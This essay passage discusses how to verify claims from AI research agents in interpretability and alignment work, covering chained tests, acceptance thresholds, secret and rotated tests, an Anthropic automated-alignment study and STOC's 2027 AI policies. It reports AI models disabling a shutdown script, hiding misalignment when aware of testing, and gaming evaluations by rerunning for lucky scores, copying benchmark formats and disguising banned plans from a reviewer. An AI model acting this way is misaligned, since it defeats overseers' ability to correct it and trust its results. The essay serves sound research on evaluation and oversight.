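The agent's wording should match the level of evidence it has reached. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. Common examples were a probe result written up as "the model encodes X" and a patching result written up as "the circuit". The estimate is rough because Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the main annotation. It marked 53.5% of the claims as potentially too strong, but only 41.9%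 when it repeated the task through an automated pipeline. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording, not whether the findings were true.

### What a chain of tests achieves

Suppose agents submit 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, and each test passes 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones.

| Tests that a claim must pass | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are true |
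|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Two independent tests | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Two tests, when half the false claims that pass the first also pass the second | 64 | 45 | 59% |
| Three independent tests | 51 | about 1 | 98% |

If 80% of true claims and 10% of false claims pass an independent test, passing it multiplies the odds that a claim is true by $0.8/0.1 = 8$. If the second test overlaps with the first, so that half of the false claims that passed the first also pass the second, passing the second multiplies the odds by only $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$. It would take more than four such tests to add as much evidence as one independent test.

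Two tests overlap when the same flaw can let a claim pass both. Two sets of held-out prompts overlap if they use the same sentence template, and two reviews overlap if the same language model wrote them. An evaluator should therefore choose each test to catch errors that the earlier ones would miss. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, for example, flexible maps passed a test on held-out sentences but failed a comparison with a null model. The evaluator can measure the overlap between two tests by submitting claims known to be false and counting how many pass both.

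The order of the tests doesn't change which claims pass all of them, but it can change the cost considerably. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, paid human researchers $150 an hour and estimated that an agent costs about $4 an hour. At those rates, an expert check that takes 2.2 hours, the average in the study by Bai and colleagues, costs $330. If an automated test takes one agent-hour, running it first on all 1,000 claims costs $4,000, and having experts check the 170 that pass costs another $56,100. Having experts check all 1,000 claims first would cost $330,000, plus the cost of running the automated test on the claims that pass.

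Null models often take much less compute than that, and estimating uncertainty by resampling the prompts can reuse stored activations, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out. Held-out data should come late in the sequence of checks because it becomes less reliable with each use.

### How strict the standard should be

Stricter standards also reject more true findings. In the example, two independent tests reject 36 of the 100 true claims, and three reject 49.

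Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true, $C$ the cost of accepting a false claim and $B$ the cost of rejecting a true one. Accepting is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and a claim that has passed one test falls just short at 47%. If accepting a false claim is 19 times as harmful as rejecting a true one, the threshold is 95%, and a claim must pass three independent tests to reach it. For a lead, $C$ may be only a few hours of computing, so the threshold can be very low.

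Explanations of mechanisms usually deserve a higher standard for acceptance. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan and colleagues kept the lower of two judges' scores because they considered it more harmful to credit a wrong mechanism than to undervalue an incomplete one.

When a safety decision rests on an agent's claim, the threshold for accepting the claim should be higher if it suggests that the model is safe than if it suggests a problem. Suppose an agent reports that a model can't tell when it is being tested, and a company would rely on this to release the model. Wrongly accepting the claim could put an unsafe model into use, so $C$ is large. If the agent instead reports that the model can tell, the company would test the model further. Wrongly accepting that claim would waste some time, but wrongly rejecting it could be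 dangerous.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The existing alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour, but when the company's interpretability researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. This was good reason to distrust the original zero, even without a full account of how the model recognises tests. Showing that 8% is the rate in ordinary use would take much more evidence, since the intervention only partly solved the problem.

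Wrongly rejecting a claim does less damage if the evaluator records the result accurately. Eftekharizadeh treats a claim that fails a test as "not established", because the model could still use the information elsewhere or in a form the test could not detect. A database could keep such claims open and list the test each one failed, so that researchers can retest them when a better test exists.

### Statistics, usefulness and freedom to explore

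Researchers disagree about what the main test should be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that every claim should come with null models, a measure of uncertainty and a statement of scope, except in exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

Nanda and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, prioritize usefulness and judge research by proxy tasks, which are concrete and measurable and stand in for a larger goal such as catching a deceptive model. They came to this view partly through their work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 they measured how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with few active features, but they learned little about whether the features were useful. They learned more by testing the prediction that probes built on those features would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly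 false, and they made autoencoders a lower priority.

They also recommend trying simple methods first. In one of their experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. They could test this causal explanation without looking inside the network, by stating in the prompt that shutdown took priority. With that change, the model always complied.

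A proxy task can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal.

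The two sides overlap in practice. Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to test on different data and to ask how the proxy could diverge from the goal. They also accept a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, so their approach covers much of the middle of the ladder. Someone who uses a probe only on data like its test data doesn't need a full account of the mechanism. The case for requiring one is stronger when people expect a tool to work in untested conditions, such as on a future model.

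Researchers also disagree about how closely to tie exploration to objective tasks. Nanda and colleagues suggest exploring freely for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then looking for a proxy task that the insights help with. They report that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more loosely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. One commenter on their post objected that scientists can rarely say in advance how a major discovery will be useful. Nanda and colleagues accept that some of the field should do purely curiosity-driven work.

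Agents make free exploration easier, but they also produce far more leads than people can follow up. The ladder lets them explore freely as long as they label the results as leads and keep the log. But another agent might mistake a lead for an established description and build on it. A shared database could prevent this by storing each claim's level and blocking causal studies from citing leads as evidence.

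### Agents that learn to pass the tests

The pass rates in the table apply when each claim gets one attempt. Suppose agents may resubmit a failed claim with new prompts, up to three attempts in total. A false claim with a 10% chance of passing each attempt passes at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$, and a true claim almost always passes. If this were the only test, only 29% of accepted claims would be true, down from 47% with one attempt. An evaluator therefore has to count all known attempts, including private ones recorded in a log.

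Training can do more damage than retries. If a developer rewards an agent whenever a claim passes, the agent will learn to produce claims that the tests accept, whether or not they are true. Suppose this raises the pass rate for false claims from 10% to 40% on each of two independent tests. The share of accepted claims that are true would fall from 88% to 31%. A pass rate for false claims measured on one agent may therefore be far too low for an agent trained against the same tests.

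An evaluator can keep part of the test secret by publishing the kind of evidence required but not the prompts, the control components or the false claims mixed in to measure the error rate. Each verdict still reveals something about the hidden material, so the evaluator has to limit submissions. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test is fair.

Rotating the tests reduces both problems. The evaluator retires each test after a set number of uses and publishes it for others to inspect. New tests may be harder or easier than old ones, so the evaluator should run some earlier claims through each new test for comparison. Rotation doesn't help much if only the prompts change. An agent that has learned what a particular AI judge scores highly can use that knowledge on any prompt, so the judges and the types of test have to change as well.

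Some tests are hard to game even when everyone knows the format. For example, the agent could submit its explanation before the evaluator chooses several interventions at random and compares the explanation's predictions with the results. An agent can pass consistently only if its explanation correctly predicts the results of those interventions.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues gives a practical example of a chain of acceptance tests. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small open models out of ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents were changing models' behaviour rather than explaining it, but they faced many of the same bad incentives as interpretability agents.

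A method had to pass a series of checks:

1. Before training, the agent wrote a short paper describing the method. The system froze this text before anyone saw results, and AI monitors compared it with the code and looked for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data.
2. The trained model had to improve on three to five public benchmarks without a significant loss of general ability. The agents knew which benchmarks these were but did not see the test questions.
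3. The researchers tested leading methods on a further benchmark that the agents' instructions never mentioned.
4. An auditing tool called Petri had another AI model invent new scenarios and try to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns.
5. The researchers repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the public benchmarks. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose which methods to test further, so they treat it as a validation set. They regard Petri as the real test because they did not use its results to select anything. The chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every Petri comparison.

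These tests are not fully independent. The larger models were tested with the same hidden benchmarks and auditing tool, so the results could show whether a method worked on only one small model but could not expose a flaw in the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also both auditor and judge in Petri, and it may share blind spots with the Claude agents that designed the methods.

The check on general ability was the weakest part. A method failed only if its score was clearly below the untrained model's, and with 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, a drop of up to 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. If the methods had no effect and the results were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be 1 in 1,024. The true chance is higher because some methods shared a starting model, but the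 pattern still suggests real damage. Reducing the largest drop that could pass from 12 points to 3 would take about 16 times as many questions.

A monitor and a second review found that agents also cheated on the tests in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a banned plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. However, the reviewer that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation.

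In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so the result is weaker evidence than the audit results for the small models. A new kind of audit would have been a better final test.

A method also has to work where people intend to use it. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which nine Claude agents greatly outperformed human researchers at using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The effect vanished when Anthropic tried the winning method on its production models.

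Passing all these checks shows that a method changes behaviour on the tests, but not why. That may be enough for a training method. But several public benchmarks rarely exist for an agent's explanation of an attention head, so the evaluator would have to build the tests first.

### STOC 2027

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for accepting papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee wanted to limit the number of papers, maintain their quality and avoid talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their work.

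STOC's *Call for Papers* for 2027 limits each author to five submissions. It requires every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the contents. Authors must disclose substantive use of AI and post their papers publicly. Public posting lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality, and the committee expects it to discourage unfinished drafts.

Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author appears and explains the main ideas, though authors can prepare the slides with AI. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. STOC thus accepts that it may reject some papers with correct theorems to have speakers who understand their results.

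The committee calls the rules experiments. Submissions rose despite the limit, from about 800 at each of the previous two conferences to 1,665 on STOC's public list for 2027. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, although there might have been more submissions without the limit.

Reviewers of interpretability papers could also ask for a video in which the author names the strongest rival explanation and describes the experiment that ruled it out. An author who had only passed on an agent's report would probably struggle to do this. But a confident author can explain a false circuit well, so an interpretability conference would also need to run the agent's code and test its claims on new prompts, much as STOC requires papers to include proofs that reviewers can check.
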